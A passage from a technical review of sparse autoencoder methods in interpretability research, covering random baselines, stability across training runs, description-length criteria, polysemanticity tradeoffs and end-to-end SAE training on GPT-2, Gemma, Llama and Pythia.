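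A repeat of the comparison covered another layer of Gemma and one layer of Llama 3 8B, with three runs of each SAE. Fully trained SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 of them and at editing in 20. With only three runs, a gap that isn't significant is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

The editing score is also coarse. An edit that does nothing fails to change the chosen fact but preserves all the others, so it should score about 0.5. On Llama, one SAE with a random decoder explained none of the variation and performed at chance on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The test could separate dictionaries more easily on layer 12 of Gemma, where scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.74.

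### Rare features in a synthetic test

Korznikov and colleagues also measured recovery directly, using synthetic activations built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average. They trained SAEs with the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE matched only three of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. The last three SAEs still explained about 67% of the variation.

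These activations were much more crowded than those of the 50-feature toy model, where BatchTopK succeeded. With 20 features in 100 dimensions, accidental overlaps between features disturb the measured strength of each one by about 0.44, compared with a typical strength of 1. But the TopK result shows that training can find the right dictionary, so the other failures can't be due to missing information in the activations.

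In a second version, features ranged from very rare to present in about 6% of samples. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them common. The objective does little to make an SAE learn rare features, because leaving them all out would barely change the average error. About 58% of the features appear in fewer than one sample in 1,000, and together they make up less than 2% of all appearances.

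The ranking of SAE types may not carry over to other tests. Korznikov and colleagues also used *SynthSAEBench*, where TopK again recovered the directions best and Matryoshka did worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs learned the best features on the same benchmark, so training details probably matter as well as SAE type. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, every type recovered the directions better at an L0 of 100 than at 20. The benchmark has 34 features present on average, so this supports the earlier finding that setting L0 too high does less harm than setting it too low.

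### Interpretable latents in untrained models

Heap and colleagues used a different baseline, randomizing the language model instead of the SAE. In a model with random weights, no later layer has learned to use any feature. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the trained weights, the weights before training, and random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In one version, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a token never had the same vector twice.

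They scored 100 latents from each SAE by giving a language model each latent's description and asking it which tokens they had highlighted correctly. The control scored near chance. The trained and random models scored much more alike, though the gap between them was wider in small models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that interpretability scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

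A random network still gives each token a consistent pattern, which an SAE can find. In a randomized version of the largest model, for example, one latent fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". If an input is a sparse sum Dz, multiplying it by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse code z but different directions. Toy experiments also suggested that random layers with nonlinear steps can make their inputs look sparser.

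For a high interpretability score to be evidence that a model uses a latent, unused latents must tend to score lower. In the larger models, latents from networks that had learned nothing scored about as well as latents from trained ones, so a high score is very weak evidence of use. The "Stark" latent correctly describes something in the activations, which makes it a feature of the activations in the sense introduced earlier, but it is not a feature of the model.

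Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while in random models they mostly responded to one or a few. Some latents in the trained model responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. An average score hides this difference because a latent for a single word is easy to describe.

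### Whether more interpretable dictionaries steer better

If a latent matches a feature that the model uses, adding the latent's direction to an activation might change the output as its description suggests. Wang and colleagues tested this for 100 latents from each of their 90 SAEs. A language model gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, fitted the instruction and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. The researchers chose the best of six steering strengths on five instructions and measured the score on another five.

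Average scores were between 0.13 and 0.17, depending on the language model. Across all 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298. If there were no ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs would also steer better about 65% of the time.

| L0 | Correlation between interpretability and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
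| 820 | −0.05 |

Only the correlation at an L0 of 50 was statistically significant. Each row compares just 15 SAEs from three language models, so differences between the models may explain part of the correlation. Wang and colleagues don't report the average steering score at each L0. Within four of the five SAE types, the correlation between interpretability and steering across L0 values and models was 0.32 to 0.42. Since interpretability fell as L0 rose, steering may have got worse too. The fifth type, Gated SAEs, had a correlation of −0.20.

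To find latents that steer well, they then amplified each latent after the words "From my experience," and measured how much the model's confidence in its next token changed. Selecting latents by this measure raised the average steering scores to between 0.29 and 0.40. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage improvement in steering score was −0.07, which is not clearly different from zero.

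Wang and colleagues take this to mean that interpretability and usefulness diverge even more for the most effective latents. The evidence for that is weaker because they compared interpretability with the improvement in steering, and an SAE with a low starting score has more room to improve in percentage terms. They also kept whichever selected group of latents steered best, which raises the final scores.

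Poor steering doesn't prove that a latent is wrong. A latent that detects an opening bracket may help the model close it at the right point, without making the model write more opening brackets. A correct description of the inputs that activate such a latent would poorly predict its effect on the output.

### How far different training runs agree

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same latents if training reliably finds a single best dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with pairs of TopK SAEs. They matched latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a pair as shared if both matchings produced it and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M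 and 30% of their 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B.

In nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents, on average, appeared in no other run. Some of these were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865. A researcher who trains only one SAE will therefore miss some interpretable latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared other L0 values and types of SAE:

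| SAE type | L0 | Variation explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |

For TopK SAEs, agreement between runs was higher at lower L0, as Paulo and Belrose also found. That doesn't make the lower L0 correct, because different runs can learn the same mixtures of features. Agreement was highest for SAEs with an L1 penalty, which encourages both shrinkage and absorption. More training increased agreement at first, but about 8% of latents in the main setup remained unstable after 10 billion tokens.

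Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of stable latents and groups of unstable latents four times as large. Removing the unstable groups did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable latents fire less often, but at their average rates the larger groups still accounted for about 1.6 times as many firings.

Latents that differ between runs can still cover the same space. The unstable latents in one run lay mostly in a lower-dimensional subspace that also captured the unstable latents of other runs. In a toy model, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features freely in 32 dimensions and confined another 20 to a plane. SAEs recovered the first group almost perfectly in every run, but a typical latent for the second group reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Features such as the circle representing weekdays could cause the same ambiguity,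 although the researchers haven't shown that this explains every unstable latent.

Agreement between runs is also a useful check because it distinguished trained models from random ones, which interpretability scores had not done. On a randomly initialized GPT-2, most latents were unstable over a wide range of similarity thresholds.

### Evidence from interventions

Defenders of SAEs can cite cases in which changing latents had the expected effect on a model, such as the Arabic-script and "short" latents described earlier. These results are hard to explain if latents are only convenient labels, though a latent can have a real effect and still have a misleading description, as the "short" latent did.

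In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used a task whose mechanism researchers had already studied in detail. GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this behavior to groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The heads detect the repeated name and its position, then copy the other name to the output.

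Makelov and colleagues used this knowledge to build a comparison dictionary. For each name in each role, and for the order of the names, they took the average activation over prompts with that property and subtracted the overall average. The resulting directions let them edit one property at a time, such as changing the expected answer from Mary to another name. They then tested how well they could make the same edits using a few SAE latents.

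Some types of SAE trained on prompts for this task allowed edits about as effective as those using the comparison dictionary. These edits are stronger evidence than an interpretability score because they act on parts of the network known to do the computation. SAEs trained on general web text also had interpretable latents for the task, but the best results came from SAEs trained on the narrow set of task prompts, which have far fewer features for the latents to represent. A set of latents can also pass the test by giving good control, even if their directions differ from those the researchers derived.

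An editing test would be much more informative with both a comparison dictionary of this kind and a random baseline than with only one of them. The dictionary shows how close an SAE comes to a good result, and the baseline shows how much of the SAE's score is due to training.

### Which results concern the objective

The random baselines mainly expose weaknesses in the metrics. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and partly random SAEs at the same L0, and the trained ones reconstructed better every time. The objective therefore distinguished them even where probing and editing didn't. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against the method. Similarly, the weak link between interpretability and steering scores doesn't show which, if either, tracks the true features.

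SAEs can achieve similar reconstruction on trained and untrained networks, so a good trade-off between sparsity and error isn't evidence of learned computation. The synthetic test shows that averaging the error gives rare features very little weight. Different training runs on the same objective produce different dictionaries, but those runs don't show whether the dictionary that best meets the objective would contain the features the network uses. To test that on a real model, researchers would need to compare dictionaries with equal reconstruction error and different L0, and check which one matches the directions that later layers read.

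## Measuring explanations in bits instead of active latents

L0 counts every active latent equally, regardless of dictionary size. At the extreme, minimizing L0 favors a dictionary with a separate latent for every activation, a useless case that Gao and colleagues set aside in a footnote. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) suggests choosing SAEs by description length instead.

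Measuring explanations in bits comes from the minimum description length principle in statistics, which prefers the explanation that takes the fewest bits to state among those that fit the data well enough. Picking one latent out of 25,000 takes more bits than picking one out of 500, so when a wider dictionary reduces the number of active latents, the extra bits needed to identify each one offset at least part of the reduction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe this as a move from counting the entities in an explanation to measuring the information in it.

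### A message in two parts

A sender can use an SAE to send a large set of activations to someone who will accept a certain amount of error. The sender transmits the SAE's decoder once, then a code for each activation. The receiver runs the codes through the decoder to rebuild the activations. The description length is the total number of bits in the decoder and all the codes.

A code has to specify which latents are active and how strongly. Picking one latent out of D takes log₂ D bits, and its value takes B bits at whatever precision the sender chooses. An average code therefore takes at most

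L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits. The true cost can be lower. A list of 65 latents means the same in any order, and a code that ignores the order saves about 300 bits. A sender can also give common latents shorter names.

Under this formula, doubling the dictionary's width adds one bit for each active latent. If an SAE with 25,000 latents uses 65 at a time, at 7 bits per value, an SAE twice as wide gives a shorter description only if it reaches the same error with about 62 active latents or fewer. Extra width therefore increases description length only slightly, and the measure still strongly favors sparse codes.

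### Three codes for GPT-2

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrated the bound with GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 numbers. They compared a published SAE with two extremes, using 7 bits per value throughout:

| Code | Active entries | Bits for each | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 7 + 14.6 | 1,405 |
| The activation itself | 768 | 7 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible input | 1 | 7 + 1,999 | 2,006 |

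Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, which doesn't follow from the bound. Their inputs are sequences of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ possible inputs, and specifying one takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. The bound adds 7 bits for the latent's value, which gives about 2,006 bits, but they multiplied by 7 instead. With the corrected figure, the SAE still has the shortest code, but its advantage over the last row shrinks from a factor of ten to a factor of 1.4.

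A bigger problem with this case is that they describe the dictionary as having one entry for each activation in the dataset but count every sequence that could occur. Joseph Bloom trained the SAE in the example on 300 million tokens, according to its model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*. Picking one of 300 million activations takes only 28 bits, so the code takes 35 bits including the value. By this count, a dictionary that memorizes the training data gives a code 40 times shorter than the SAE's.

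The bound gives this result because it omits the bits needed to describe the dictionary. Each latent's direction has 768 numbers, which take 5,376 bits at the same precision. For 25,000 latents that comes to about 134 million bits, or 0.45 bits per token over 300 million tokens. The memorizing dictionary takes 5,376 bits per token, as many as sending the activations. Adding the 35 bits for the code brings its total to 5,411 bits per token, the most of any option.

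Ayonrinde and colleagues don't count the bits needed to describe the dictionary, because the number per token shrinks as the dataset grows. This is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size but not for one that grows with the data, such as the memorizing dictionary that the method was supposed to exclude. Their forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* acknowledges that the decoder takes more bits as the SAE gets wider, but drops the term for large datasets. Comparisons between very different widths should include it, since with a million latents it would add about 18 bits per token in this example.

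The comparison with the raw activation is also uneven, as Ayonrinde and colleagues point out, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance. A direct code for the activation is much shorter if it is allowed the same error. By Shannon's formula for Gaussian data, an ideal code needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits, for each number. That is 1,473 bits for the whole activation, close to the SAE's 1,405. Both figures are upper limits, so either code could be shorter. But most of the apparent compression comes from tolerating error, so the example is weak evidence that GPT-2's activations are built from sparse features.

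### When a joint latent saves bits

Description length gives a different answer from L0 about the joint latents discussed earlier, which fire in place of two others when both features are present. If features are simply on or off, a latent that is active on a fraction p of inputs takes on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits to transmit. This quantity is the entropy, and it is the lowest average cost a code can approach over many inputs. A latent that is always on or always off costs nothing, and one that is on half the time costs one bit.

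Suppose features A and B are independent and each is present in 10% of inputs, so both are present in 1%. With one latent per feature, L0 is 0.20, and encoding which latents are active takes 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits per input, where H is the binary entropy. If we add a joint latent for inputs that contain both features, the separate latents are each active on only 9% of inputs. This lowers L0 to 0.19 but raises the description length to 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits.

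| How often both are present | Latents | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | A and B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% (independent) | A alone, B alone, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 9% | A and B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 9% | A alone, B alone, both | 0.11 | 0.598 |

Minimizing L0 favors the joint latent whether the features are independent or nearly always occur together. Minimizing description length favors it only in the second case. This is an improvement, because a latent for a chance combination gives a reader no new information.

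A small correlation is enough to change the result, however. With these frequencies, the joint latent saves bits once both features are present in about 2.5% of inputs, which is a correlation of 0.16. Many related features in language are more correlated than that. The forum version adds that the condition is stricter if the dictionary has a fixed size, because the joint latent then takes a place that could go to a new direction that would reduce the error.

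In this example, each combination of A and B corresponds to exactly one combination of latents in either dictionary, so a code for all the latents together would need the same number of bits for both. Coding the latents one at a time takes extra bits to the extent that some latents help predict others, because the sender transmits the shared information more than once. So the dictionary with the lowest total is the one whose latents are closest to statistically independent.

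Minimizing description length is sensible if the aim is to find the factors behind the data and those factors are roughly independent, but it is a poor guide to which features a network uses. If A and B nearly always occur together, a joint latent gives a shorter description even when later layers use A and B separately. The shortest description can therefore identify, at best, what *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* calls features of the activations, rather than features of the model.

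### Why Ayonrinde and colleagues code each latent separately

A sender who wanted only the shortest message would exploit every correlation between latents, or replace the linear decoder with a more powerful nonlinear one. Ayonrinde and colleagues rule this out by requiring independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several latents together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. For example, "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to "big blue bouncy ball". Similarly, the reconstructed activation is the sum of the vectors that the active latents contribute.

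They require independent additivity because people can hold only a few concepts in mind at once. With 25,000 latents there are about 312 million pairs, so nobody could check how the meaning of each latent depends on all the others. Independent additivity also makes interventions easier to predict, since a person can change one latent without checking which others are active. An ordinary SAE's linear decoder meets this condition, but a nonlinear decoder generally doesn't.

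The independent additivity condition is hard to apply consistently. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a network's raw activations as an example of values too entangled to understand one by one, but they treat those same values as independently additive in their GPT-2 comparison. The neurons' contributions add up as vectors, but their meanings don't if each neuron responds to several unrelated things. A linear decoder guarantees only that the vectors add up, so whether the meanings do too still has to be tested.

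They also infer from the condition that the number of bits needed to send a code is the sum of the bits needed for each latent, which doesn't quite follow. If "Canada" is active, "North America" is more likely to be active too, and a sender can use that to shorten the message without changing what either latent means or contributes. Adding up the bits for each latent is a choice of coding scheme, and different schemes can rank the same dictionaries differently.

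### Coloured shapes, animals and the choice of code

The earlier example of coloured shapes shows the effect of this choice. Suppose blue and red squares and circles are equally common. A dictionary of colours and shapes has four latents, each active half the time, so coding them one at a time takes 4 × H(½), or 4 bits. A dictionary of whole objects also has four latents, but each is active a quarter of the time, so coding them requires only 4 × H(¼), or about 3.25 bits. Minimizing description length latent by latent therefore also selects the dictionary of whole objects, which is the error that critics had attributed to sparsity.

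If the sender codes all the latents together, the preference disappears, and both dictionaries cost two bits, as mentioned earlier.

Here, coding the separate latents uses extra bits because "blue" and "red" are redundant, since one is on exactly when the other is off. An SAE can avoid this redundancy by setting its decoder's offset to a red square and using one latent to change red to blue and another to change a square to a circle. Each latent is active half the time, so the code takes 2 bits even when coded one latent at a time. With one of the objects as the offset, the object dictionary needs three latents and takes 2.43 bits. Its L0 is 0.75, compared with 1 for the colour and shape latents, so minimizing L0 still favours whole objects, while minimizing description length now favours separate properties.

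This fix doesn't work for larger sets. With 20 equally common colours and 50 equally common shapes, describing an input takes 12.8 bits with 70 separate latents and 11.4 bits with 1,000 object latents. The object dictionary needs 930 extra directions, which would take about 5 million bits in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But it saves 1.4 bits per input, so it makes up for those bits after about 3.6 million inputs, far fewer than an SAE sees in training. Which dictionary takes fewer bits therefore depends on the code, the offset and the amount of data, none of which is related to whether later layers read colour and shape separately.

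The choice of code also matters for absorption. In a hierarchy such as "animal" and "bird", an ordinary SAE tends to learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird". Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a code that sends the specific latent only if the general one is active. This code uses H(pA) + pA × H(q) bits, where pA is the frequency of the general feature, pB is the frequency of the specific one, and q = pB/pA.

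The earlier frequencies for animals (25%) and elephants (5%) give these costs:

| Latents and code | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "elephant", coded separately | 0.30 | 1.098 |
| "Other animal" and "elephant", coded separately | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| "Animal", then "elephant" only if "animal" is active | 0.30 | 0.992 |

With separate codes, description length favors absorption, just as L0 does. The hierarchical code reverses the ranking, but only by 0.017 bits per input. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the hierarchical code is always shorter than the code for the absorbed pair. But using it requires building the hierarchy into the SAE's encoder and decoder, so someone has to know or learn which features belong under which. The improvement comes from that extra structure, which measuring in bits, unlike L0, gives a reason to look for.

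Other uses of entropy can fail to distinguish the two dictionaries. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many features a layer represents from each latent's share of the total activation. It exponentiates the entropy of these shares, so that n equal shares give a count of n. In toy models, the estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the true number of features. For the two-by-two coloured shapes, the estimate is four features with either dictionary, because each dictionary has four latents with equal shares.

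### Choosing an SAE for handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digit images. They trained BatchTopK SAEs directly on the images, so there was no other network whose features the SAEs could have recovered.

They trained SAEs of different widths and L0 values to reach the same mean squared error on test images, 0.0150. Next they rounded the latents' values as coarsely as they could without noticeably affecting the error. About 5 bits per nonzero value was enough, and changed the error by only about 0.0001. Finally, they calculated the entropy of each latent's rounded values, summed these entropies for each SAE, and looked for the SAE with the lowest total.

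Description length was lowest at an intermediate L0. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 used most of their bits to encode the values of the active latents, and their latents looked like small spots or blurred patterns spread over the image. Very wide SAEs with a low L0 used more bits to specify which latents were active, and their latents resembled whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for longer pen strokes that could each appear in several digits.

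This is the best evidence that minimizing description length can find a level of detail that minimizing L0 misses, since minimizing L0 would have produced latents for whole digits. Strokes are reusable parts, and they match how people produce digits. But Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the latents by eye, on a single dataset, and a network trained to classify digits might rely on something other than strokes. They also noticed, without testing it systematically, that the number of dead latents, which never fire, seemed to start rising at about the width where the description length did. If this holds elsewhere, counting dead latents would be an easy way to tell that a dictionary has become too wide.

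### The need for equal error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can't choose an L0 for a dictionary of a given width, because changing L0 changes the error, and the method only compares SAEs with nearly equal error. A researcher therefore has to train many SAEs to find combinations of width and L0 that can be compared. Ayonrinde and colleagues list the computation this search requires as a limitation and suggest adding the entropy to the training loss.

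Which SAE is best may also depend on how much error is allowed. A reader of the forum version asked whether one SAE might be better with few bits and another with many. The authors expected this for SAEs that use the same precision throughout, but they hadn't tested it.

One answer to the objection is to count the bits needed to describe the error too. To send the activations to some fine precision, a sender would also have to transmit what the SAE left out. If that remainder behaves like Gaussian noise spread evenly over d dimensions, reducing the error from E₁ to E₂ saves (d/2) × log₂(E₁/E₂) bits. For GPT-2, going from 7% unexplained variance to 6% saves about 85 bits, about as many as four more active latents would take at 21.6 bits each. This would allow comparisons between SAEs of the same width, but it treats equal-sized errors alike, whether or not the rest of the network is sensitive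 to them.

Matching the error doesn't prevent latents from mixing features at low L0 either. In the 50-feature toy model, the correct dictionary would need more active latents to match the error of a trained SAE with an L0 below 11. When width and precision are equal, the bound depends only on L0, so it would rank the correct dictionary lower, as the usual plot does. The method is safer when the error tolerance is close to zero, where mixed latents no longer have this advantage, but SAEs on language models never reach errors that low.

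Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless credit description length with avoiding unwanted splitting, giving a principled choice of width, and making the explanation unique. The uniqueness claim is about ties. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* uses an example from Gemma Scope to show that two explanations can have equal L0 and equal error, and proposes using description length to choose between them. Description length can break many ties, but the coloured shapes show that it can also create one, and modest correlations bring back the joint latents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open how to ensure that an SAE picks out latents that affect the model's behavior.

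### What it costs to require one concept per latent

Description length does not measure whether a latent stands for a single concept. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, add this as a separate requirement and study how it trades off against rate and distortion. Those terms come from compression theory, but here rate is L0, not a number of bits, and distortion is the reconstruction error.

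Their activations are sums of known concept directions, each either present at strength 1 or absent. They measure polysemanticity as 1 minus the squared cosine similarity between each latent and its closest concept, averaged over latents. A latent that points exactly along one concept scores 0, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts scores ½. The earlier mixed latent, 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, scores about 0.31.

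Mencattini and colleagues' most general theorem states that tightening the limit on polysemanticity can never reduce the lowest L0 that achieves a given error, nor the lowest error at a given L0. The proof is that a stricter limit rules out some SAEs and adds none, so the best remaining SAE can match the previous best but not beat it. They summarize the result by saying that monosemanticity is never free, which is stronger than the theorem, and they acknowledge elsewhere that the increase in L0 or error can be zero.

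To show that it is sometimes positive, they assume that the concepts are perpendicular, that the SAE has no offsets, and that every latent is a plain sum of concepts, with no fractional shares. If each latent stands for one concept, then

error + L0 = true L0

because every concept present either has an active latent or adds 1 to the error. Now suppose that the best SAE under some limit on L0 reaches an error that no monosemantic SAE can reach under the same limit. Then any monosemantic SAE with an error that low has to exceed the limit, and the equation shows by how much.

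In the earlier example, f₁ appears alone in 40% of samples and together with f₂ in another 40%. Separate latents for f₁ and f₂ reconstruct every sample with the true L0 of 1.2, while latents for f₁ and f₁ + f₂ do so with an L0 of 0.8. But when the latents are coded one at a time, the separate latents take H(0.8) + H(0.4), or 1.69 bits, while the other pair takes 2 × H(0.4), or 1.94 bits. So the disadvantage of monosemantic latents depends partly on measuring the length of an explanation by L0, and description length favors the correct dictionary in this example.

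### Joint occurrence or correlation

Mencattini and colleagues also ask when merging concepts lowers the error. They consider three concepts and an SAE with only two latents, both of which may fire. The SAE can represent the second and third concepts and leave out the first, or it can merge the first and second into one latent that fires when both are present. Merging gives the lower error if the first concept is present in more than half of the inputs that contain the second.

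They conclude that the condition depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated. Two independent concepts that are each present in 60% of inputs meet it. Two concepts that are each present in 1% of inputs do not, even if each is present in 40% of the inputs that contain the other, which makes their correlation about 0.39.

The SAEs in the earlier experiments had offsets and could mix in a small share of a feature. This theory allows neither, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict those experiments, in which SAEs mixed correlated features and left uncorrelated ones alone. The difference between the results also matters less for sparse features. Without a positive correlation, the condition holds only if the first concept is present in more than half of all inputs, and few features of language are that common.

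They add conditions under which an SAE should split concepts, using one latent for a pair of concepts and another for just one of the two. If both latents may fire, however, a separate latent for each concept can reconstruct everything that these two can, so splitting can lower L0 but not the error. Splitting can lower the error when only one latent may fire, as in the example with f₁ and f₁ + f₂.

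In experiments, Mencattini and colleagues dropped the assumption that concepts are perpendicular. They put 20 concepts into six dimensions, with an average of about 0.6 present per sample, and trained TopK SAEs with limits of one to eight active latents and an added penalty on polysemanticity, using seven random seeds. SAEs with stricter limits on polysemanticity had a worse trade-off between L0 and error. In a smaller test, they started an SAE with three latents close to the correct directions for three of four concepts, and training rotated the latents into mixtures with lower error, as in *Sparse but Wrong*.

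They infer that reducing polysemanticity without increasing L0 or error requires different training data, not a different architecture. This follows for the SAEs in their theory, where the outcome depends only on concept frequencies. In practice, researchers may accept higher L0 or error to reduce polysemanticity, as with Matryoshka SAEs, which have slightly worse reconstruction.

### Auditing interpretability metrics

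The same paper uses the theorem to test the metrics that researchers apply to real SAEs. Mencattini and colleagues took published SAEs for Gemma from the benchmark SAEBench and looked at pairs in which one SAE had both a higher L0 and a higher error than the other, or was equal on one of the two. They reasoned that a good measure of polysemanticity should be lower for the SAE with more room on both. They counted how often each metric gave the opposite order, where random guessing would do so half the time:

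| Metric | Wrong order, TopK SAEs | Wrong order, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 89% | 99% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% |

No metric did well, and automated interpretability, the most expensive, did worst. But the theorem doesn't support such a strict test. It concerns the *least* polysemantic SAE possible within each limit, while the audit compares particular trained SAEs. An SAE that uses more latents and still reconstructs worse may just be a bad SAE. It may also have a narrower dictionary, and the hedging experiments showed that narrow dictionaries mix features more. A perfect measure would then rate it as more polysemantic, and the audit would count that as an error.

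## Training dictionaries on the model's output

L0, description length and reconstruction error depend only on the activations at one layer, so they can't show which patterns the rest of the network uses. In 2024 researchers began training SAEs to preserve the model's output, either alongside its activations or instead of them.

### Patterns the network never uses

To make the earlier example of two numbers on a curve concrete, suppose a network takes in x and y and outputs 2x + y, and every input in its data lies on a circle of radius 1. The network computes the same sum for points off the circle, so it doesn't rely on the circle. An SAE with 12 latents spaced evenly around the circle can rebuild each point from one active latent, with an average squared error of about 0.02, and each latent would be easy to describe as an arc. Two latents pointing in opposite directions along (2, 1) would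 preserve the output exactly, also with one active at a time, but their average squared error in rebuilding the points is 0.5. The 12 latents therefore score better on the usual objective.

Networks can also create structure that they don't use. Suppose a layer has to compute x² for a number x between 0 and 1. Each neuron can only produce a bent line, so the layer approximates x² with ten neurons: ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 0.1), and so on up to ReLU(x − 0.9). Adding 0.1 times the first to 0.2 times each of the others gives x² to within 0.0025. The next layer uses only this weighted sum, which is a single direction in the ten-dimensional space of neurons. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 36% of the variation in the ten neurons lies outside that direction and has no effect on the output. An SAE trained on reconstruction has to reconstruct this variation too, and may well have no latent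 for x².

With only ten neurons, inspecting the output weights would reveal the right direction. That would be much harder in a layer whose 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, using ten neurons for each. The functions' ten-dimensional spaces would overlap, and only one direction in each might matter. An SAE's latents could still look interpretable, because each would tend to fire when a particular function was in use.

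Even when the network uses a curve, it may divide the curve differently from an SAE. An SAE might cover a curve through ten dimensions with 500 latents, each for a short segment, while the network uses only 100 directions. The network's directions could be spaced more coarsely than the SAE's along most of the curve but more finely in a few places that matter for later computation. Those places can't be identified from the activations. SAEs trained on the input to GPT-2 Small's first layer do divide a curve into segments, with latents for different positions in the text.

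Defenders of SAEs reply that a layer's activations contain everything the later layers need, so they are still a good place to start. They also suggest switching a latent off afterwards to check whether the network uses it. This can identify latents with no effect, but it doesn't show that the others are the network's own units. In the circle example, switching off the latent for the arc around 30 degrees changes the output from about 2.2 to 0, although the network has no unit for that arc. A better test would move the input off the circle and check whether the network still computes 2x + y.

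These examples are constructed and don't show that such problems are common, but there is some evidence from real models that reconstruction error is a poor guide to what affects a model's predictions. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random disturbances to activations and measured the change in the model's prediction loss. The size of a disturbance was only weakly related to its effect, and disturbances of the same size could differ in effect by up to a factor of 1,000, depending on their direction.

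### Three ways to train the same autoencoder

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) proposes training SAEs to find functionally important features, meaning those that help explain the network's behaviour on its training data. The method replaces the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the rest of the model, and compares the resulting predictions with the original model's. As before, training updates only the SAE.

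They compared three losses. Here a is the activation at the SAE's layer, â is its reconstruction, and p and p̂ are the model's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement:

Local: ‖a − â‖² + φ‖z‖₁

End-to-end: KL(p̂, p) + φ‖z‖₁

End-to-end with a downstream term: KL(p̂, p) + φ‖z‖₁ + (β/(L − l)) Σₖ ‖aₖ − âₖ‖²

The local loss is the usual SAE loss with an L1 penalty. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero only if they are the same. In the last loss, the SAE sits at layer l of a model with L layers, and the sum compares the activations at each later layer k with and without the SAE.

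Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with 46,080 latents for GPT-2 Small, using about 400 million tokens. To compare SAEs more closely at layer 6, they chose three SAEs that worsened the model's predictions by similar amounts. Without an SAE, GPT-2 Small's loss on the test text was 3.139.

| Training loss | L0 | Live latents | Increase in GPT-2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
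| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream term | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

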